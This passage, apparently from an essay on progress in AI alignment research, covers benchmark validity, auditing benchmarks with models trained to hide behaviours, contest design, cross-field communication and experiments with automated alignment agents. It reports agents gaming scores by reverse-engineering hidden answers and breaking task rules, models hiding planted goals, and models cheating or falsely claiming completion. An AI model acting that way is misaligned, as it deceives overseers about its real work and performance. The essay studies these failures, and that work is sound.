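Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80 percent.

Ren and colleagues found that capability correlated at 78.7 percent with scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and at 62.1 percent with scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so these two "alignment" benchmarks were about as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests are. Training computation alone predicted the scores equally well. A company could therefore raise both scores by training a larger model and report the increase as progress on alignment.

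This is strong evidence about those two benchmarks but weaker evidence about tests for deception or hidden goals, because the two benchmarks measure what people like, and people like competent answers. The calculation is also imprecise as a general check. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40 percent as low, but with 26 models, a measured 40 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70 percent. The correlation also wouldn't change if a technique made every model safer by the same amount, because the models' ranking would stay the same. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

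*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found that many prominent AI benchmarks were built with little attention to whether they measure what they are said to measure. Tests presented as measures of knowledge or reasoning in general mostly covered science and engineering, especially mathematics. Capability can also distort a safety score in a way that a correlation would not explain, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at recognising tests.

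### Benchmarks for interpretability and auditing

Alignment researchers now have benchmarks that come closer to measuring what they care about. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced one for methods that explain how language models work, with four tasks and five models. One half tests whether a method can find the circuit a model uses for a task, meaning the components that matter most and the connections between them. The score reflects how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce what the whole model does. The other half tests whether a method can find where the model stores a particular piece of information, such as whether to carry a digit in an addition. To score the method, researchers change the information stored there and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should.

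Distributed alignment search, a method that learns from labelled examples, did best in the second half of the benchmark, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. These results came a year and a half before Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable. They suggested that sparse autoencoders might not be worth the extra trouble, although the benchmark had not tested whether people could interpret neurons.

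Other groups soon improved on the early results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a contest based on the benchmark found better circuits by combining several methods and by ignoring components whose effects were unstable. In the second half, the largest gains came from more flexible methods, some of which trained small neural networks to locate the information. These gains are harder to interpret because a flexible enough network may learn to do part of the task itself, in which case its success reveals less about the model under study.

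MIB's entry rules may matter more for an unexpected advance. Entrants have to submit circuits, scores for each component, or a rule for converting the model's activity into features, along with a location in the model where the rule applies. Someone whose method describes that activity in ordinary prose can't enter, however good the descriptions are. MIB can therefore compare today's kinds of explanation well but could easily miss a new kind.

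*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can discover what is wrong with a model. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator examines them with whatever tools the researcher gives it. The most effective tools used other AI models to write a wide variety of questions for the model being examined.

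An auditor can use any method, which makes this benchmark much better able to reveal an unexpected advance. Its main weakness is that results depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made models harder to audit. Nobody knows which of these most resembles a goal that a model might pick up by accident, so a tool that did well on all 56 models could still miss such a goal.

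Sheshadri and colleagues have also released the models, so other people can repeat and extend the work, but the answers are no longer secret. An investigator that knows the list of 14 behaviours can guess from it, and later AI models may have read about the benchmark in training. The released models are best for developing methods, and somebody else should keep a separate set for testing those methods.

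### Running a better contest

A funder could apply the lessons of ImageNet and CASP by running a yearly contest in finding hidden behaviour in a model. The organisers should score the outcome and leave the method open, for example by asking each entrant to predict what the model will do in situations that the assessors have chosen but not revealed. An entrant who has found a secret loyalty should predict well, whether the evidence came from neurons, interviews or a new kind of statistical test. Predictions are also easier to mark fairly than written explanations.

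The organisers should also report each score at several levels of resource use. Machine learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which encouraged researchers to develop methods that learned from little data. Tables of the highest accuracy have largely replaced those plots. An auditing method that does best with few resources may be the most promising entry even if it loses when every method is given the most.

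The benchmark should follow CASP in testing methods on answers that are not yet public, so that nobody can train on them. Entrants would hand in their methods first, and a team that isn't competing would then train perhaps 40 new models, 30 with hidden behaviours and 10 without. The 10 clean models would expose methods that report a problem in every model. The team should use several ways of planting behaviours, at least one of them new, and publish a separate score for each. If a method finds half of the 30 planted behaviours, its score has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to rank similar methods, but precise enough to show a lead as large as AlphaFold 2's.

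The contest could also include a problem that nobody has solved, as Lupas and colleagues did with their X-ray data. A developer might offer a model that sometimes behaves oddly for unknown reasons. Entrants could not look up the answer, and if an explanation leads to a change that stops the behaviour without damaging anything else, that explanation is probably at least partly right.

To check that general capability does not explain the results, the organisers should run every auditing tool with the same AI investigator, then repeat the test with a weaker and a stronger one. If last year's tools match the new ones when given the stronger investigator, the tools have not improved. A benchmark that scores models needs the calculation by Ren and colleagues, plus a comparison of the same model with and without the safety technique. *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (Spelda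 and Stritecky, 2026) suggests a broader version of this rule for benchmarks that steer AI research systems, which is to keep them diverse by ensuring that scores on each one are hard to predict from existing tests. Random scores would also be hard to predict, so the organisers should first check that repeating the test gives similar results.

Organisers need to start renewing a benchmark before scores reach their ceiling. By 2024 the best predictions for single proteins at CASP were about as close to the laboratory structures as measurement errors allow, so there was little progress left to measure. The organisers had already begun to add harder categories. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) describes how they also cut the number of scoring tools from more than 30 to 20, partly because some had become too coarse. For many protein complexes,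 they no longer told entrants at the outset how many copies of each protein were involved, since a working scientist often wouldn't know. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that the next contest, in 2026, ranked entrants on predicting those numbers as well as the shapes of complexes. An auditing contest might start preparing harder cases once the best entry finds half the behaviours. It should also keep a few easy cases, because a small advance will go unnoticed if everyone scores zero.

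Funders will also need patience, because one who judged CASP by its progress between 2002 and 2016 might have closed it just before it became most useful.

Some insights won't raise a score on any existing benchmark. Emergent misalignment was one, because nobody had thought to test for it. A new definition of deception might lower the scores of methods that looked good under the old one. The contest should therefore accept proposals for new tasks alongside ordinary entries. Each proposal would define the problem and give at least one case that the current benchmark scores wrongly, and the reviewers should include people from other fields. Pilot categories, which CASP uses, are a good way to try out such ideas. In 2022 it introduced pilots for RNA, drug-like molecules and proteins with several shapes. The assessors experimented with different measures, and the organisers built the assessors'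 recommendations into the 2024 contest.

However, proposals should not have to become tasks. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds into it. Lupas and colleagues consider it a matter of semantics whether that counts as a solution, while Koch and Peterson stress that scientists are no closer to understanding how folding happens. The difference between predicting and explaining matters more in alignment, where an auditing method that works for unknown reasons may stop working on the next model. The organisers could reserve some prize money for explaining why a winning method works and for predicting, before the next contest, where it will fail.

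## Creating common concepts and links to other disciplines and AI companies

A benchmark can show that an unfamiliar method works, but people still have to understand the method before they can build on it. That is harder when its inventors use different words, or the same words with different meanings. In January 2022, for example, OpenAI described its InstructGPT models as more aligned because they followed users' instructions better. Some alignment researchers complained, because they used "aligned" to mean that a system has the right goals, and a system with the wrong goals can still follow instructions. A newcomer who read both groups' work could easily have concluded that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem those researchers were working on.

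### The cost of poor explanations

Some ideas fail to travel because nobody has explained them well. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compare the missing explanations to the shortcuts that programmers take and later regret. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If N people all want to follow one another's research, the effort for each of them is roughly

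a + b · N

Here a is the effort of explaining one's own work and b is the effort of understanding one other person's.

Suppose a field has 50 groups, and each spends 10 hours explaining its own work and 5 hours understanding the work of each of the other 49. Each group then spends 255 hours in total. If every group spent 40 hours on its explanation, and this cut the time needed to understand it to 3 hours, the total per group would fall to 187. But a group that did this alone would spend 30 extra hours and save time only for the other groups. As the field grows, reading everyone's work becomes impossible, and people cope by following a narrower area.

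Olah and Carter doubt that many good researchers are unclear on purpose. They think researchers can't justify taking time away from new results, and that people who would happily explain ideas for a living have no career path. Hiring a less skilled writer won't solve this, because a good explanation often changes the idea itself and can take as much understanding as the original discovery.

Olah and others founded Distill, an online journal, to support such work in machine learning, which Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes as a fast-moving field without authoritative sources. Distill stopped publishing in 2021, and its volunteer editors cited burnout.

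Other disciplines have research debt too. Active inference is a neuroscience theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input and acts to make the predictions come true. It could be useful to anyone studying how an AI system pursues goals. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit, an alignment researcher, calls the presentation of many of the original papers "sort of horrible" and recommends a later book that has some fairly readable chapters. Before the book came out, an alignment researcher who had read two of the papers might reasonably have given up on the theory.

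Papers with more jargon seem to reach fewer readers. *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers* (Martínez and Mammola, 2021) examined 21,486 papers about caves, which scientists from many disciplines study, and found that papers with more specialised terms in their titles and abstracts received fewer citations. *Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena and colleagues, 2014) compared the phrases that different fields use and found that fields further apart in the citation network generally communicate less efficiently. Neither study shows that plainer writing would increase citations or improve communication between fields. Papers full of jargon may be about narrower subjects, and people who never read each other's work will develop different vocabularies anyway.

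### Cooperation without agreement

People can work together without agreeing on what their words mean. In *Trading Zone*, Galison writes that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics have separate journals and conferences, and often disagree about what exists and how to prove it, but still exchange predictions for measurements. He calls the setting for these exchanges a trading zone, because people from two cultures can trade goods that mean different things to each side.

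In the early 1900s, Hendrik Lorentz, Max Abraham and Albert Einstein had incompatible theories of electron mass. All three accepted that measurements of fast electrons could help decide between them. When an early result contradicted Lorentz's hypothesis, he immediately conceded defeat. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly, but agreed that the test was relevant. Alignment researchers who disagree about what deception is could similarly agree on what each theory predicts a model will do in a particular situation.

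A trading zone works better when people share a room. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar during the Second World War, seated physicists beside electrical engineers. An experimental physicist there complained that seminars rarely went into enough detail and that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread".

The theorist Julian Schwinger joined the laboratory to work out how microwaves behave in radar equipment. He began with the full equations of electromagnetism, but gradually adopted the engineers' shortcut of replacing a complicated component with an imaginary simple circuit that behaved the same way from outside. After the war, he used the same approach in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, by representing the details that no experiment could reach with a few adjustable quantities. The engineers' idea helped solve a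 problem in fundamental physics without the engineers having to learn that physics.

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes a zoology museum at Berkeley that depended on people with little in common. Trappers wanted money, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and the university wanted prestige. The director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment affects evolution. They could all use the same animal specimens. Star and Griesemer call these specimens boundary objects, meaning things that different groups use in their own ways but still recognise as the same thing.

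The specimens were useful to Grinnell only because collectors recorded in a standard notebook where and when they had caught each animal. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that "without a label, a specimen is just dead meat". Grinnell standardised how people collected but let them keep their own reasons for collecting. The rules also had to be simple enough to follow while camping, and even then trappers sometimes broke the skulls.

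The models with hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues released could serve alignment researchers in the same way. An interpretability researcher can study one's internals, an economist can test how it responds to incentives, and a company can try a monitor on it. Each model needs a label that lists its training data, training method and the behaviour its makers intended.

### Whether alignment research adds up

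In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, argued that alignment researchers' efforts do not combine to produce faster progress. In Soares's experience, each talented newcomer with a vision pursues a new direction, so adding a fourth such person does not speed up the other three, though assistants might make one of them twice as fast. If every approach would work, but only after 30 years, starting a hundred of them would still mean waiting 30 years. Soares had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to combine their efforts, and all had failed.

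One reply is that nobody knows how long each approach will take, so trying more of them raises the chance that one succeeds early. If each has the same chance of success every year and would take 30 years on average, ten independent approaches would produce their first success after an average of three years, as fast as if ten teams had worked together perfectly. But if each needs 10 years of groundwork and then another 20 on average, ten approaches would take an average of 12 years, and a hundred would still take more than 10. Soares's worry is justified to the extent that the groundwork is unavoidable. These estimates also depend on the approaches not all sharing the same mistake, and on somebody being able to recognise the one that worked.

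Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, objected that some research programmes, such as interpretability and the supervision of very capable AI systems, are much easier to share out than the ones Soares had in mind. Later work has supported this. Cunningham and colleagues built on unfinished results from Conjecture, and several groups extended the discovery of emergent misalignment within months. Soares seems right about founders with their own theories, but wrong about experimental work, where one group can use another's data or code without sharing its vision.

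Other critics blamed the field's habits. On alignment forums, a researcher who invents a new framework may get more attention than one who extends an old one, while academic reviewers usually insist that authors build on earlier work. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* also complains that much of the work posted on the forum LessWrong rests on intuition when it could start from established scientific theories. Funders can change these habits more easily than the way visionaries think. They could ask every applicant to name the closest existing work in another discipline and explain why it isn't enough.

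### When a common vocabulary becomes a trap

*Disagreements about Alignment* proposes that researchers deliberately build consensus on the foundations of their research programmes by stating their assumptions, explaining their frameworks better and looking for faults in them. Stating assumptions is useful even without consensus, because outsiders can then see which assumption to challenge.

Consensus is riskier. If funders had required everyone to describe results in terms of sparse autoencoder features when those were popular, the researchers who went back to neurons would have found it harder to get support.

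Galison argues that physics is stable because its parts do not all change at once. When quantum mechanics overturned existing theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters carried on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Alignment researchers could aim for the same stability. They should agree early on file formats, test tasks and how to record what they did to a model, since those can survive a change of theory. They should wait to settle what "goal" or "deception" means until the choice of definition changes the result of some experiment.

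### Translating a problem for outsiders

Specialists in other disciplines can't help with alignment until somebody describes a problem they know how to work on. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million. It offers grants of up to £1 million to researchers from any discipline, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* concentrates on areas that UK AISI thinks AI safety researchers underrate.

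UK AISI typically describes each problem in the terms of the discipline it is addressing, explains why the problem matters for alignment, breaks it into smaller questions and suggests reading. It has also looked for researchers in the forums they already use. For example, in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) invited theorists, including some who had never worked on safety, through the forum of the Lean community, whose members write computer-checkable proofs.

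Economists have studied a problem similar to training an AI system when nobody knows everything it will be able to do. In their problem, an employer wants to pay a worker by results but doesn't know all the ways the worker could do the job. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that the contract with the best guaranteed result for the employer pays the worker a fixed share of the output.

Suppose the employer knows of one method, which produces output worth 100 and costs the worker 25 in effort. With a half share, the worker can gain 50 − 25 = 25 by using it, and will switch to an unknown method only if that gives at least as much. The worker's half of the output must then be worth at least 25, so the employer's half is too. In general, if the known method produces y and costs c, and the worker's share is s, the employer gets at least

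(1 − s) · (y − c/s)

This guarantee is highest when s is the square root of c/y, which is one half in the example.

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out where the result fails for AI. Carroll assumed that the worker can't severely harm the employer. Suppose the worker finds a gamble that takes no effort and is equally likely to produce 400 or to destroy 1,000 worth of the employer's property. The worker can't pay for the damage, so the contract pays 200 half the time and nothing otherwise. The worker takes the gamble because it pays 100 on average, but the employer loses 400 on average.

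Economists can now study what the employer should offer when unknown actions can do great harm, and how much useful work is worth giving up to make harm less likely. They can start without understanding neural networks, but they will need to know how AI systems differ from employees. Standard economic models don't include one difference that UK AISI notes: developers can change what an AI system is trying to achieve by training it further, and a system aware of this may try to avoid being changed.

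Other disciplines need alignment problems put in different terms. For complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents the supervision of very capable AI as a game between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weaker verifier. In one version, one AI system argues for an answer and a second estimates whether each of its claims is true. The existing proof gives the second system more computing power than the first, and UK AISI asks whether a protocol could work if the second had less. Learning theorists often prove that a method fails in only a small fraction of cases and treat those failures as random. UK AISI warns that an advanced AI system could choose the cases in which the method fails.

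When researchers translate alignment problems for other disciplines, their own interests affect which problems reach outsiders. UK AISI acknowledges that many of its questions concern debate and related ways of supervising AI, and plans to cover other areas in the same detail. A funder could pay a second team, with a different view of alignment, to write its own research agenda for the same disciplines.

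Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is written mainly for people who already know machine learning. It lists problems whose solutions members of Anthropic's alignment team thought AI developers would find useful, including many that Anthropic lacked the capacity to work on. One is to detect automatically when a strong model understands something that a weaker one does not, which the team believed nobody had explored. Such a list shows outsiders what a company might adopt, but it goes out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic gave AI systems' inability to do novel research as one reason they were not yet catastrophically dangerous, but they can now do it. Every agenda should therefore have a date and somebody responsible for revising it.

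### Who writes safety papers now

A 2026 study gives some idea of whom a translated agenda has to reach. The researchers used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract, covering every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 until partway through 2026. They identified 2,328 AI safety papers, whose share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. They then searched the papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check the matches. Such organisations were involved in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026, about 16 percent.

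The fall from 56 percent is smaller than it looks, because with nine papers a single mistake changes the share by 11 percentage points. In the study's totals, which allow a better comparison, about 600 of the roughly 2,300 searchable papers had a link to one of these organisations. That implies about a third of the papers before 2026, so the share has roughly halved.

Even that figure depends on uncertain judgements about which papers count as safety research and which organisations belong on the list. The language model classified papers by their abstracts, and researchers may have started using safety terms for work they would once have called robustness. The list may also miss new organisations, whose papers would then count as coming from outside. But it includes Google DeepMind and the Canadian research institute Mila, which do much besides safety, so the share from organisations that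 work only on safety must be lower still. The study also leaves out blog posts, reports and workshop papers, where those organisations publish a lot, so it covers only who writes safety papers for these conferences, not who does safety research more broadly.

Subject to those limits, the number of papers without a link to the listed organisations rose from 4 to 804. Many of their authors may never have attended an alignment fellowship or read an alignment forum. Someone who wants to tell them about an insight should offer a conference tutorial or write a survey in a journal they read. The dedicated organisations also have far more research to follow. The two conferences counted for 2026 accepted 999 safety papers, which would take one person 25 working weeks to read at an hour each.

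### Getting ideas into and out of AI companies

Many insights are of little use until a company applies them, because only the company can change how it trains and monitors its models. Hilton has expressed concern about communication breaking down between alignment researchers and the companies that may need to implement their solutions.

How far outsiders can develop an idea on their own depends on their access to models. Anyone who can use a model can test its behaviour. People who can also fine-tune it may discover effects like emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. Researchers need access to a model's internal activity to build a probe, and a training system to test a new way of rewarding a model. They can do both with open models, but a company will still want to know whether the methods work on its own models.

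The Alignment Project supplies some of the missing resources. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic are contributing computing power. This lets outside researchers run larger experiments, but it doesn't give AI companies a reason to adopt the results.

AI companies publish less than outsiders would like, because a finding that makes a model safer may also help a competitor. So outsiders can't tell which of their ideas a company has already tried and dropped. Companies could at least publish more of their failures, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders, since a failed method usually reveals less to competitors than a successful one.

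Joint research avoids some of these limits. In the tracking study, Google DeepMind employees helped write 107 safety papers, but the company led only 42 of them. On the other 65, outside researchers had a colleague who knew how the company worked, and the company had an employee who understood the idea well enough to explain it to others.

Embedded evaluators are a newer link to AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an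 agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements should mainly help knowledge get out of companies. An evaluator can check a company's claims against internal evidence and see which tests fail in practice. But when METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers got METR's conclusion without most of the evidence they would need to judge it or learn from it.

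The evaluators will probably do less to bring ideas in. If they recommended a monitoring method and then judged whether it worked, they would be assessing their own advice. Confidentiality presumably also stops METR from telling one company what it learned at another. They could still regularly publish the questions they couldn't answer with existing methods, so that outsiders would know what to work on, without revealing much about any model.

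A secondment is better suited to bringing an idea into a company. An outside researcher would spend six months with the company's safety team and try a method on the company's models. Cohen and Levinthal's examples suggest that a few days would not be enough to learn how the company works. The contract should specify what the researcher may publish, and should at least let them say whether the method worked.

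### What to pay for

Surveys are a sensible first step when a neighbouring discipline has produced more papers than anyone in alignment can read. Two authors, one from each field, will catch more than a single author would. If nearly all the survey's references, or nearly all its later citations, come from one field, it has not connected the two.

A glossary costs little and can prevent arguments in which people use one word for two things. It should record how each group uses a term, including conflicting uses, and give an example that fits one group's definition but not the other's. Funders should worry if applicants start copying its definitions into proposals to please reviewers, because the glossary has then begun to determine which research is acceptable.

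Textbooks suit material that has stopped changing, such as the statistics of comparing models. A textbook on sparse autoencoders from early 2024 would have needed rewriting within about a year. One reader of Soares's argument wondered what an elementary textbook by all the leading alignment researchers would contain. Asking ten of these researchers for a list of chapters would take little effort. If the lists barely overlap, the field isn't ready for a general textbook, and funding one would probably produce a book about its author's approach.

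Important ideas that are badly explained need a paid explainer, and Olah and Carter are right that this should be someone capable of research. A funder could offer a researcher a year's salary to explain one difficult body of work, with the same standing as a research grant. The funder should judge the result with a test rather than by page views. Ten people from another discipline would read the new explanation, ten similar people would read the original papers, and everyone would try to solve a problem that requires the idea. If the first group enjoys the reading more but is no better at solving the problem, the explanation has failed.

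Paying a gatekeeper to watch other fields is worthwhile when ideas arrive too irregularly for a survey to catch. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer and complexity theorist, who could tell alignment researchers about a relevant result long before they would find it themselves. Most groups will need someone less eminent who can spend more time on the role, perhaps one day a week for several years. To guard against gatekeepers who recommend only their former colleagues' work, a funder should appoint two from rival schools of thought. Each year, it should also ask the gatekeepers' current colleagues to name an outside idea they have tried. If none of them can, the gatekeepers may be choosing badly, or their colleagues may not know enough to use what they hear.

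## Preparing for insights produced by AI systems

Gatekeepers, mentors and paid explainers help people learn from one another. An alignment insight may now come from an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. These systems also read the field's papers and build on them, which the theory of absorptive capacity does not cover.

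*Minds and machines* (Pedota, 2026) points out that three decades of research on absorptive capacity assumed that only people learn. People link new ideas to what they already know, whereas AI systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. Pedota therefore thinks AI systems give a company a second way to absorb knowledge. Drawing on interviews at eight companies built around AI, Pedota calls this a "dual learning architecture", in which people and AI systems both learn. The company then needs good data as well as knowledgeable staff who understand AI well enough to use what it finds.

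An AI system can recognize, assimilate and use an idea before any person has understood it. For example, it might find a technique in a statistics paper, adapt it and use it to improve a model overnight. The research field would benefit from the idea even though nobody in the field had learned it. That may be good enough if people can check that the model improved.

### Nine agents and one score

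The first of two experiments at Anthropic took a problem with a clear score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate this by letting a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model's answers contain mistakes, and the strong model should learn the task without copying them. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

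The ceiling is how well the student does when trained on correct answers. The score is 0.75 if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student reaches 75 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this in April 2026. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

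In the experiment that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports, each agent could train models, and all of them shared code and findings on a forum. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still got almost three times the human score. Telling the agents exactly which steps to follow made them perform worse, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

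The comparison with people was uneven. Two people cannot work 800 hours in a week, and these two were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see each score, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from choosing whatever suited that particular test.

Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. With some retuning, the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice the human score. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on maths but worsened the results on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the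 full account describes one that had scored 0.78. One trial of one idea is weak evidence about the others, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences badly.

The agents also tried to game the score. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which the task was not supposed to allow. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever version happened to score best. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified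 the entries that cheated.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The second experiment, in August 2026, covered more of what alignment researchers do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) addresses ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, invented facts and leaking private information. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. The agents first received a survey of published methods. They then had up to 48 hours to repeatedly propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and see the score.

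Each behaviour had between three and five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of its benchmark scores, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 40 percent on another would score 60 percent. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

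The best methods closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for exploiting loopholes in a goal) of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing mostly did well in open-ended audits with Petri and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent.

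Those two figures measure different things. The 85 percent is the average of the best methods from several runs, each of which typically involved about 150 attempts. The 20 percent is the average of six human ideas that their inventors had not been able to test or revise. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Since the agents' method closed 82 percent of the gap in that run, the best human proposal must have closed about 68 percent, which puts the agents ahead by much less than the headline figures suggest.

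The agents' lead was larger elsewhere. In charts published by Chen and colleagues, the best human ideas closed 10 percent of the gap on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), while the agents closed 67 percent. On flattery, the figures were 12 and 26 percent. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. At $4 per agent per hour, that is about $130, not counting the computers used for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

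Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. For jailbreaks, they also gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 attempts. This appears to conflict with the April experiment, where different directions helped a lot. One possible reason is that the August agents had all read the same literature survey, which may already have contained most of what the human ideas offered.

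When Chen and colleagues removed that survey from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. When the agents could not read one another's results, the share fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. These are single runs, so the differences may be partly luck, but they suggest that AI systems, like people, benefit from prior related knowledge and from sharing results. Pedota's contrast between human and machine learning may be too sharp for agents like these. The agents also seem to share a human weakness, since 98 percent of their methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique.

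### What the time limit and the benchmarks leave open

Most research consists of finding out why the first idea failed. The researchers in the August experiment had no chance to do this, so we can't infer from the result how they would have done with a week, a computer and the same AI tools. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that people at the leading AI companies may have better ideas.

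Before the agents started, people chose the ten behaviours, found tests for them, and read samples of questions and answers to check that the tests made sense. The agents then searched for ways to raise the scores on these fixed tests, so an insight such as emergent misalignment, which nobody had a test for, would have been outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues say new or very rare failures would also have been outside it.

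Even on known problems, a method can score better on a benchmark without working better elsewhere. When one team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), it closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0 percent on a second, and results on a third got worse. Using several benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In audits for deception, where lower scores are better, a method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4 and the winning method scored 5.7. That difference is within the margin of error, so the agents' later gains on the benchmarks may have added nothing in more realistic conversations.

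The check on general abilities was also loose. It used so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri audits of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve results on those audits, and a released model has to behave well in many situations that they do not cover.

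### Errors that look like progress

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, May 2026) makes the strongest case for caution. It argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything.

Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge badly, such as deciding what a test on a small model implies about a much more capable one. If developers train an AI system on human approval of its answers to such questions, the system learns to produce answers that people approve of. The remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

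Some errors will also be unlike human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Current models make cruder mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29 percent of the time.

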